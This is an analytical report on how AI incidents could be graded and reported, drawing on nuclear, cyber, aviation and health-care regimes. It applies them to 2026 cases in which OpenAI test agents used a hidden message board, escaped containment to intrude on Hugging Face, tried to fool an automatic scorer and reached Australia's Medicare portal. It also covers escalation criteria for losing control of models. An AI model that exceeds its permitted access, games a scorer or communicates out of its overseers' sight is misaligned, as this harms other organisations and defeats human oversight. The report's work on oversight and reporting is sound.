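| 3 High | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on them | Joint federal response |
| 2 Medium | May have an impact on them | Agencies' normal procedures |
| 1 Low | Unlikely to have an impact on them | Agencies' normal procedures |
| 0 Baseline | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential | Routine monitoring |

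The national interests include public health and safety, national and economic security, foreign relations and civil liberties. The response changes most between levels 2 and 3. An incident at level 3 or above counts as "significant", and officials can set up a Unified Coordination Group to handle it. In this group, the FBI leads the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security leads help for victims, and the intelligence agencies share what they know.

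Unlike the upper half of INES, this schema grades what is likely to happen as well as what has happened. A break-in that has done no damage yet can reach level 3 if damage is likely. But the tests depend on words such as "may" and "likely", and two competent analysts can easily disagree about those. The EU's rules for banks instead use thresholds that anybody with the data can check. Gomez and colleagues cite examples such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption.

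### Scales proposed for AI

*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts first list behaviours that would signal danger, then look for documented evidence of each. The paper lists seven: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal competently, and gradual drift in behaviour.

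At level 0 nobody has observed any of the behaviours. At level 1 they have appeared only in research or controlled tests. At level 2 there have been isolated cases in real use, and at level 3 such cases form a consistent pattern. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more of the behaviours in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5 controls have failed, corrections don't work and there is harm at scale. The levels describe the state of the world more than any one event, much like a national terrorism threat level. The institute left the responses for each level to later publications.

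Gomez and colleagues designed a flowchart for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, with three outcomes: escalate, alert or discard. Assessors first ask whether AI was a cause and whether the case is in scope. They then escalate at once, even without proof of harm, if a model has given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if the weights of a dangerous model have leaked and nobody has confirmed that they are contained, or if the developer can't confirm that it can shut the system down.

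Everything else goes through slower checks. Assessors look for related incidents and grade them together, because thousands of small harms with one cause could each fall below the threshold on their own. They grade the harm on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic and escalate events in the top two levels. They then consider whether the harm is crossing borders or is irreversible. A near miss leads to an alert if it could have been severe and could recur at other developers.

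Two of their choices address problems with the older scales. They leave out intent because people rarely know it when they have to decide, whereas the federal definition of a control incident depends on who instructed the agent. When it is unclear how much of the harm is permanent, assessors start from the worst case that fits the evidence and revise it downwards, whereas Fukushima's rating started low and climbed. Starting high will produce more false alarms, which can also harm people, as the swine flu programme showed. Starting high makes the most sense when the response is a phone call and the least when it is something like vaccinating the entire population.

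The team tried the flowchart on ten real cases. Five led to escalation and two to an alert. One of the alerts was for an exposed database with 1.5 million access tokens for AI agents. The criteria exclude no field of use, yet the team discarded reports about Israel's AI targeting systems because military uses were out of scope. If the people who wrote the criteria apply them inconsistently when they have time to think, officials will do so under pressure. The harm levels are also vague, since "severe" means a "serious, potentially lasting impact". Gomez and colleagues mention an earlier project in which human and machine ratings of severity disagreed in a fifth of cases.

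### Grading the attack on Hugging Face

The July attack is a good test for all of these scales because it was alarming and did limited harm.

INES doesn't cover software, so the incident has to be compared with the scale's criteria in each of its three areas. Nobody was hurt, which gives a 0 for people and the environment. For barriers, the agents' spread through OpenAI's research network resembles contamination inside a plant, but INES measures contamination in units of radioactivity, and there is no equivalent unit for access to computers. The third area is defence in depth, where level 2 is for significant failures of safety provisions and level 3 is for a near accident with no provisions left. OpenAI's isolation failed and its monitoring didn't cover the tests, but Hugging Face's staff stopped the intrusion on their side. The choice between 2 and 3 depends on whether Hugging Face's defences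 count as part of the system. The agents had also left OpenAI's site, which would be a release if it were a reactor, but INES provides no way to measure the size of this one.

The WHO's questions work better, if they can be applied to AI incidents. On 16 July the attack was unusual, and it could plausibly spread abroad because developers in many countries use Hugging Face. Those two yes answers would have been enough to trigger notification, five days before OpenAI said whose agents were involved. But the second question, which asks whether an event is unusual or unexpected, becomes less useful as incidents become common, and by October another escaped agent was hardly unexpected.

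Under the US schema, the known losses suggest level 1 or 2. Level 2 seems right for 16 July, because it would be hard to call an impact "unlikely" while an unknown intruder had access to a platform from which so many companies download software. Level 3 would require evidence that demonstrable national harm was likely. Ratings under the schema also depend on the attacker's intended result, such as stealing information or destroying data. Many of the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, which fits none of the usual motives.

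The attack could be a level 1 or a level 4 on the Institute for Security and Technology's scale. It began in a controlled test of unreleased models, which points to level 1. But it also met conditions for level 4, because in a single case the agents acquired resources without permission, tried to deceive the scorer, pursued the wrong goal very competently and did measurable harm to another company. The institute's summary doesn't specify whether a case must meet every listed condition, or what to do when a test escapes into the real world.

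The flowchart's result depends on when the assessor applies it. On 16 July nobody knew who the developer was, so no developer could confirm that it was able to shut the agents down. Read literally, the flowchart calls for immediate escalation in that case. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible only when it contacted Hugging Face about revoking credentials and heard that they had already been revoked. An assessor who started after that would find a developer in control again and move on to the slower checks.

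The harm there would probably count as "substantial", one level too low to escalate. Looking for related incidents wouldn't change much. The crash of 4 July falls within the 30-day window for incidents with a shared technical cause, but assessors add up harm, so harmless warnings don't raise the total. The border check could still lead to escalation, because confirmed harm in a second country is enough, however small, and Axios reports that the agents got into other outside systems as well. Otherwise, the attack would result in an alert, because the same failure could plausibly happen at other developers.

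Most of these grades are low because the scales measure the harm an event caused, which in July depended heavily on the goals the agents happened to be pursuing. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. With the same access and the same OpenAI barriers in place, agents with a goal that required deleting data could have done far more damage.

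California's frontier AI law has this weakness too. Gomez and colleagues point out that it counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. However, a separate clause covers models that deceive their developer in ways that materially raise catastrophic risk.

INES handles this problem better than its reputation suggests, because it grades damage to a plant's safety barriers separately from harm to the public. Three Mile Island exposed the public to very little radiation but was still rated level 5 because its core was badly damaged. An AI scale could also grade loss of control separately from harm, based on how much access the agents gained, how long they had it before anyone noticed, and whether the developer could have stopped them. Most of this information would be in the developer's logs within days. The hard part would be setting the levels, because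 nobody has agreed how much access is as serious as a melted core.

Someone also has to grade each event. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers see most hazards first but have the least incentive to report them. OpenAI itself labelled two of its October incidents "critical", and nobody can tell how that label compares with Anthropic's judgement of the visa applications. Almost 80 countries have a national officer for INES ratings, but none has an equivalent for AI.

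## Compulsory reporting and its deadlines

A government that wants developers to report their own incidents may have to compel them. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a slide deck from the May workshop, distinguishes reporting, which is formal notification to a designated authority, from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. A reporting law must specify who must report, what triggers the duty, when the reporting period begins, who receives the report, what the recipient does with it, and what happens to anyone who fails to report.

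### Nuclear plants

The accident at Three Mile Island began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. The regional office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees US reactors, learned of it at 7.45. The following year the NRC required immediate reporting over a dedicated telephone line to an operations centre that it staffs around the clock.

The company that holds the plant's licence must report emergencies. It decides in advance which instrument readings and other conditions at the plant count as an emergency. Once those readings are available in the control room, the operators should declare the emergency within 15 minutes, then alert state and local authorities within another 15. They must call the NRC immediately after that, and no later than an hour after the declaration.

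Lesser events have longer deadlines. Operators have four hours to report that safety systems automatically shut down a running reactor, and eight to report a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working, even if nobody needed the system that day. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) cites a Connecticut plant that reported in 2024 that its secondary containment, a barrier against radioactive releases after a meltdown, had been out of action for eight hours, though there was no sign of a meltdown. Shift staff can apply triggers like this without judging how dangerous the event is.

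The first call need not fully explain the event. The operators call again as the situation changes, and for most such events the company sends a written report on the cause and repairs within 60 days. The NRC publishes the notifications and can fine a company or order a reactor to shut down. Since Three Mile Island, it has also stationed at least two inspectors at each plant, which makes it harder for a company to hide an event.

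Even when reporting is compulsory, some reports are never made. In 2011 the NRC's inspector general found that more than a quarter of plant operators were not properly reporting equipment defects as required by a separate regulation. The auditors attributed much of this to confusing guidance. Some companies believed they had to report a defect only if it had already caused a reportable event.

### Critical infrastructure and the 72-hour rule

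The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would extend compulsory reporting to a far larger group. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, estimates that its draft rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, including water, energy, healthcare and banking. The draft rule would exempt most small businesses, but certain hospitals, defence contractors and other organisations would have to report whatever their size.

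Under CIRCIA, the victim of a "substantial" cyber incident must report it within 72 hours, and must report any ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) lists the tests for a substantial incident, which include a substantial loss of confidentiality, a serious effect on safety and a significant disruption of operations.

The 72 hours start when the organisation reasonably believes that a reportable incident has occurred. An article on Mondaq illustrates this with a water utility whose control system starts communicating with the outside world. The cause could be a misconfigured device or the start of an attack. Staff need some facts before they can reasonably believe either, but they can't wait for a full forensic investigation. If an outside security company holds the logs and takes days to hand them over, the utility is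 still responsible for reporting on time.

Under the draft rule, the report describes the affected systems, the timeline, the weaknesses the attacker used and the victim's response so far. The victim then sends updates until it tells CISA that the incident is over. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) notes that the victim would also have to keep the relevant records for two years. CISA can question an organisation it suspects of failing to report, then issue a subpoena, which the Justice Department can enforce in court. Government contractors also risk losing their contracts, according to a law firm's guide on Mondaq. In return, the Act bars regulators from acting against a company solely on the basis of its report.

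None of this is in force yet. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then its own targets of May and September 2026, partly because companies objected to the breadth of the draft. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule can take effect no sooner than 60 days after publication, so it looks likely to start in early 2027, nearly five years after Congress voted for a 72-hour deadline.

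CIRCIA requires the organisation that suffers an attack to report it. If the rule had applied in July, Hugging Face might have had to report the intrusion, depending on its size and sector. OpenAI would have had to consider whether its agents' takeover of its own research cluster counted. Neither company would have had to explain why the agents misbehaved.

### Missing reports and unread ones

Under-reporting is hard to measure because nobody can count the reports that were never made. The FBI came close when its agents spent about seven months inside the systems of Hive, a ransomware group, and could see whom it had attacked. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said in January 2023 that only about 20 per cent of those victims had reported to law enforcement. Most had no general duty to report, so the figure gives a rough idea of how much a voluntary system misses, but not of how much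 a legal duty would add.

The AI figures are much rougher. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. His own tally of unauthorised actions during training and tests exceeds 80. He doesn't explain how he counted, and his company sells products for this kind of problem. But CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that developers often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

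Some of the silence about incidents is rational because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report records what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which is the information a plaintiff or prosecutor would want.

Agencies also have to use the reports they receive, and there is less evidence that they do than one might expect. Ortega gives examples from nuclear power, such as the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, which led the NRC to start a research programme and, in 1980, to issue new fire rules. But the NRC would have heard about such a notorious accident under any reporting system. Spotting a pattern in hundreds of dull reports is a harder test. CISA is supposed to use CIRCIA reports to send help, find trends and warn other potential victims, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). On 9 November, CISA introduced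 a form that describes attackers' methods in standard terms, so that staff can connect incidents that look unrelated. This is a sensible step, but CISA has lost staff and has yet to handle the compulsory reports.

### The rules for AI

Several AI reporting rules already exist, and they differ a good deal in what they count as an incident.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
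| NRC rules for nuclear plants | A declared emergency, or a listed event or fault even without harm | 1 hour for emergencies; mostly 4 or 8 hours otherwise | NRC operations centre | 1980, with later changes |
| CIRCIA | A substantial cyber incident; a ransom payment | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours from payment | CISA | Final rule under review; probably early 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, by type of system |
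| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models, with the Code of Practice | Serious incidents; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of weights | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
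| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident, such as loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, on similar lines to California's | 72 hours from determining that one occurred | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
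| Federal practices of October 2026 (voluntary) | A control incident or near miss | None in hours or days | NIST and the NSA; CISA where the law already requires it | 16 October 2026 |

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU Act, so the Code's deadlines bind only those who sign it. The Act's duty to report applies to every developer of a general-purpose model that the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

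The federal practices cover the widest range of incidents of any of the AI rules, including near misses and incidents that never leave the developer's machines, which the other rules mostly ignore. But they also impose the weakest obligation, with no deadline and no penalty. The nearest thing to a time limit in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* is a request that developers share details with the public "as early as feasible" where appropriate.

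California can fine the largest developers up to $1 million per violation, but they have to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Most of the events of 2026 didn't meet that condition, so the reporting deadline wouldn't apply to them. The NRC's rules are better designed on this point than any of the AI laws, because a nuclear plant has to report a broken safety barrier whether or not anything got through it.

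### Washington's unfinished process

The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, has promised a firmer approach than the October practices. In October its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems.

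*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Two days later, the task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, cited Anthropic's visa applications as a reason to consider compulsory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

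By November the officials were also offering incentives. CNA reports that on 12 November they discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. The accounts differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic report based on Bloomberg's, describes a 12-month limit on liability to encourage AI companies to report incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes leniency for companies whose defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed. CNA's account is closer to Geller's. The difference matters a great deal because relief for AI companies could protect the company whose agent carried out an attack, rather than a victim such as a hospital.

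Michael told the same meeting about progress on national reporting standards, but the task force has not announced a deadline for developers. On 3 December it met the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) says the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal controls by 31 January. None of the dates it lists is a deadline for incident reports, and without one nobody can say when a notification counts as "delayed".

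The AI Incident Reporting Act, which the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House on 25 June, would give developers seven days from discovery to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would decide which models the law covers, and would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the worst incidents (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026).

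Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report certain imminent risks. The evaluators' reports are useful because they don't depend on a company reporting itself. But the bill would override some state laws on incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If the federal reporting trigger is narrower than New York's, developers could report less than they would without the bill.

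### An incident regime borrowed from three industries

Alejandro Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, designed a fuller system in 2025, borrowing from nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. US laboratories, for example, must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if an organism escapes containment, even if nobody has fallen ill.

Ortega would tie the duty to report to a "national security case", which the developer would write before releasing a model. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model poses no unacceptable risk of harms such as a large cyberattack or a biological weapon. Any event that weakens a claim in the document would count as an incident. Suppose a developer has claimed that its model can't help a technically minded amateur attack critical infrastructure, and then finds someone using it for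 guidance on attacking an electricity substation. The developer would have to report this because it shows the claim is false. Ortega contrasts this trigger with the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, an event that "could plausibly lead" to grave harm, which staff on call at night may not be qualified to judge.

The developer would have 24 hours after discovering an incident to notify a government agency, by telephone if necessary. The agency would coordinate containment if the danger was still growing. Afterwards it could demand access to the model and the developer's documents to find the cause, and then require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. This last power goes well beyond what the US bills propose.

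Ortega acknowledges that a company will have fewer incidents to report if it claims less in its national security case. He suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on some broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But broad claims bring back some of the vagueness he wanted to remove, and he doesn't say how much evidence it takes to "weaken" one.

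His argument for borrowing from the three industries is also incomplete. He groups them with AI because the worst case in each could kill thousands of people within months. That is a good reason to want reports, but it doesn't show that the same rules would produce them. The NRC can rely on instruments, resident inspectors and a small number of known sites. An AI agency would start without the instruments or inspectors, though it might also have a small number of known sites.

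The proposal covers only models that the public can use, whereas most of the serious incidents of 2026 involved developers' own tests. Ortega says a developer could in principle write a case for internal use too, and the Hugging Face attack suggests that this would be worthwhile. In such a case, OpenAI would presumably have claimed that agents under test could not communicate with each other. The message board disproved that claim in May, and a team inside the company saw part of what was happening later that month. Under a 24-hour rule, officials would then have received a report roughly six weeks before the attack, provided the team recognised what it was seeing.

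### When the clock would have started for the Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent gained access to the Australian Medicare portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

Probably no rule in the table obliged OpenAI to tell anyone. California's law requires a report of most kinds of incident only if they cause death or injury, New York's had not taken effect, and CIRCIA would put the duty on American victims. The EU's Code might treat the access as a serious cybersecurity breach, but that report would have gone to Brussels. The deadlines can still be applied to the dates of the incident. The right-hand column is based on OpenAI making the discovery on August 31, the assumption most generous to the company.

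| Deadline | Expiry if counted from the access | Latest expiry if counted from discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (Ortega) | 19 June | 1 September |
| 72 hours (CIRCIA, RAISE Act) | 21 June | 3 September |
| 5 days (EU Code, cybersecurity breaches) | 23 June | 5 September |
| 7 days (Moran's bill) | 25 June | 7 September |
| 15 days (SB 53) | 3 July | 15 September |

The notice of 10 September would have missed the first four deadlines even on that assumption. It would have met California's only if OpenAI made the discovery on or after 26 August. A legal deadline could therefore have helped. A 24-hour rule would have brought the notice forward by 9 to 39 days, and a seven-day rule by 3 to 33, depending on when in August OpenAI made the discovery.

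But all these deadlines start only when the developer discovers, or reasonably believes, that an incident has happened. At least 44 days passed between 18 June and the start of August, more than half the total delay, with no deadline running. If OpenAI had never looked, no deadline would have started. Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police also went unnoticed for 72 days, according to TechRadar. Starting deadlines at discovery even gives a careless company a small advantage over a careful one, because the careful one finds more incidents that it has to report.

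Starting the deadline at the event itself would punish companies for missing things they had no means of seeing. The NRC's emergency rule is a better model. Its first 15 minutes start when the readings are available in the control room, whether or not anyone has understood them. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be the moment its logs showed an agent outside the permitted systems. Legislators would also need to specify which logs to keep, or companies could avoid the deadline by recording less. Ortega leaves how developers should detect incidents to later research, and the October practices recommend logs and monitors but don't require them.

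Nuclear plants must also report a major loss of their ability to assess an emergency within eight hours, even when nothing else is wrong. OpenAI's monitoring of its agents' reasoning did not cover the tests that led to the July attack. Under a similar rule, the company would have had to report that gap before the agents reached anyone else's servers.

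## Learning from near misses before the accident

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a new nuclear plant in Ohio, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. In about 21 minutes the pressure in the cooling system fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the system under enough pressure to stop the water boiling. They assumed the reactor had plenty of water and shut off the emergency pumps that were adding more. In fact water was boiling in the pipes, and the steam was pushing the remaining water up into the tank and towards the open valve.

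The fuel survived, largely because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and the operators found the open valve after about twenty minutes.

### How the warning got lost

The regulator, the NRC, knew about the event, so a stricter reporting duty would have added little. But an NRC document lists it under "valve malfunctions", which is accurate but omits the more worrying part. Trained operators mistook a leak for a surplus and switched off the system that was correcting it, a mistake anyone with the same training could repeat.

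Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, had also supplied the one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Thirteen months before the accident there, a senior engineer at the company warned in writing that operators needed more precise instructions. The presidential inquiry into the accident later found that acting on his warning could have prevented it. In April 1978 an engineer at another utility sent Babcock & Wilcox a similar concern. The company took nine months to respond and never told its customers about it. It also didn't tell them that relief valves had stuck open at its plants nine times before the accident. The NRC's *Notice of Noncompliance* (1980) cited the company under the rule that requires procedures for evaluating defects or informing customers of them.

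A letter to Three Mile Island might not have helped much. Reports from other plants went first to analysts with no nuclear background, then took months to reach the training department, where they could wait several months more. The department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience. The plant also had a warning of its own when its relief valve stuck open a year before the accident. Managers responded by fitting a light in the control room, but it showed only whether the valve had received a signal, not whether it had closed.

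### The accident at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to Three Mile Island's steam generators stopped. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. The reactor shut down automatically and the relief valve opened, both as designed. The valve should have closed about ten seconds later, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident*, but it stuck open, and its indicator light suggested that it had closed.

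A reactor still gives off a lot of heat after it shuts down and needs water to carry that heat away. No instrument showed how much water covered the core, so the operators relied on the water level in the pressurizer. That level was high, so they cut the flow of cooling water, as the operators at Davis-Besse had done.

This time the reactor had been running near full power, and the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. More than a third of the system's water escaped in the first 100 minutes. The metal tubes around the fuel burst and about half of the core melted. The radioactive releases were small and had no detectable health effects, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert argues in *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* that the accident would have been a minor inconvenience if the operators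 had left the emergency pumps on. The engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had asked for more precise instructions on those pumps.

In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a writer who knew what had happened at Davis-Besse in Ohio recalls seeing a diagram of the Three Mile Island accident on television that Saturday. The writer immediately realized that the relief valve had stuck open, and found it hard to believe that the people at Three Mile Island hadn't known about Davis-Besse.

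### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In December 1979 the US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at their own plants, after one company's accident had hurt them all. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners also share the bill for a large accident at any of their plants. Jack Devanney, a blogger who favours nuclear power, says the accident made the utilities belatedly realise that they were one another's insurers.

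The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the utilities' predicament. A utility could run its own plant perfectly and still lose its business because of the worst operator in the country, so it had a selfish reason to care how that operator trained its staff.

INPO sends teams that include experienced plant operators to inspect each site, and monitors plant data between visits. It also collects event reports from plants around the world, works out the lessons for others and shares them, usually without naming the plant. Nobody did this work properly after Davis-Besse. Someone at INPO reading about that event would have had to ask where else it could happen.

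After an inspection, INPO scores the plant from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The public never sees the score, but the industry's chief executives must attend a meeting on INPO's evaluations, as Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports. An executive with a poorly rated plant therefore has to face the people who would help pay for an accident there. Michael Morris, who then chaired American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units and was less sure about its coal plants. Chief executives also run INPO. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes a board that includes 12 chief executives and two utility presidents.

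INPO membership is voluntary and INPO has no legal powers, but a utility would find it hard to leave. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, writes that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. The NRC reinforces these pressures because it relies on INPO for part of the oversight of training and can order a reactor to shut down.

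INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, privately and without much result, before the NRC shut it down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's criticism helped to force out the company's leaders only after the shutdown. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once everyone had seen what the regulator could do.

### Did INPO make plants safer?

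Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO had made today's level of safety possible and that its inspections were far more intrusive than his own agency's. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect in 1998 and found that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Fewer shutdowns also save the utilities money. INPO's Jeff Place puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million.

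But every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and operators got better training and control rooms. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place himself gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit and describes INPO as one of several bodies that helped.

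INPO membership hasn't prevented every close call. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. INPO probably made American plants safer, given how many separate incentives it put behind the same advice, but nobody can say by how much.

### Pilots who report to NASA

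Aviation had a case similar to Davis-Besse. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made an identical mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to slides from NASA (2021). The crew told their company, which had no way to pass the warning to other airlines.

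In May 1975 the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), started its own reporting programme. Pilots had reason to hesitate, because a useful report often includes an admission that the pilot broke a rule, and the FAA can take away a pilot's licence. So in April 1976 NASA took over handling the reports. The FAA Safety Briefing (2010) describes NASA as a third party with no regulatory role, which removes the names before anyone else sees a report. The FAA still helps fund the Aviation Safety Reporting System and, more importantly, promises not to punish people who use it.

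According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, usually former pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days. If they spot an urgent hazard, they send an alert without names to whoever can fix it. They may also telephone the reporter with questions, which would be impossible if reports were anonymous. They then cut off the strip bearing the reporter's name, return it as proof of filing, and destroy the original report at the end of the process.

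The strip is valuable because of what the FAA offers in return. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have become aware of it.

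Because of the words "should have", a pilot gains nothing by failing to notice an incident. Most of the deadlines proposed for AI don't address this incentive not to notice. The protection also has limits, since NASA forwards any report of a crime to the FAA and the Justice Department, and any report of an accident to the accident investigators, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, and it has received more than two million in total. Many of the fixes prompted by reports are small. After one report, Los Angeles airport decided to enlarge and move a painted cross that pilots could miss in bad weather. After another, the FAA set out to correct a chart that showed the wrong direction for a holding pattern.

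It's harder to tell whether the growth in reports has led to a similar growth in learning. NASA lists 1,556 alerts for 2014 to 2023, when it received about 928,000 reports, or roughly one alert for every 600 reports. Before 2014, there was about one for every 190. Perhaps flying has fewer new hazards to find. Many people probably also now file routinely for the protection, whether or not they have anything new to report. To handle the volume, NASA screens reports strictly and adds fewer than a fifth of them to its database.

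### Hospitals and the filing cabinet

Carl Macrae, who studies patient safety, argued in 2015 that health care had tried to copy aviation's incident reporting but had mostly copied the collection of reports. By then, the health service in England and Wales had collected some 1.7 million reports, about a fifth of them about patients falling. He compared this to British Airways in 1989, which had 47 filing cabinets full of past investigations but not enough staff to search them for patterns.

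In Macrae's view, a report is only a reason to start asking questions. Airlines could use short and often inaccurate reports because they already had investigators and decades of practice at investigating. Hospitals built the forms and databases without the investigators. Some then treated a rising number of reports as a sign of a healthy safety culture. But if staff keep reporting the same event, the organisation is bad at learning from their reports. A falling number can also mislead, because staff may have got used to the problem or given up on reporting it.

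Williams, Cooper and Carson-Stevens replied in *Opportunities for incident reporting*. Their group had analysed more than 50,000 free-text reports from general practice and similar services and developed a method for drawing lessons from them. They agreed that simply collecting more reports was the wrong aim. Macrae accepted that such analysis could help people choose what to investigate, but still thought the attention to data drew effort away from fixing things. A third contribution, Patient Safety Learning's *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016), suggests concentrating on what each hospital or practice can learn locally.

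The reply shows that a large collection of reports can contain useful lessons, but it doesn't rebut Macrae's main complaint. Babcock & Wilcox had an accurate analysis of Davis-Besse from one of its own engineers, but nobody changed the instructions.

AI developers could accumulate incident reports far faster than hospitals did. Software can file a report every time a control blocks an agent, at almost no cost, and most of those reports will be as routine as hospital reports of patient falls. A system that accepts them all would need people with the time and authority to investigate the few that matter.

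### Near misses at AI developers

The agents' message board at OpenAI was a near miss before the attack on Hugging Face, as Davis-Besse was before Three Mile Island. When the board crashed an internal service, the leaders in charge treated the crash as an outage, much as the NRC's document describes Davis-Besse as a valve fault. The warning failed to reach the right people inside OpenAI, so sharing between companies could not have solved the whole problem.

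Word from OpenAI in May might still have helped Anthropic. Anthropic's tests also gave models internet access by mistake, and hearing from OpenAI would have been a good reason to check.

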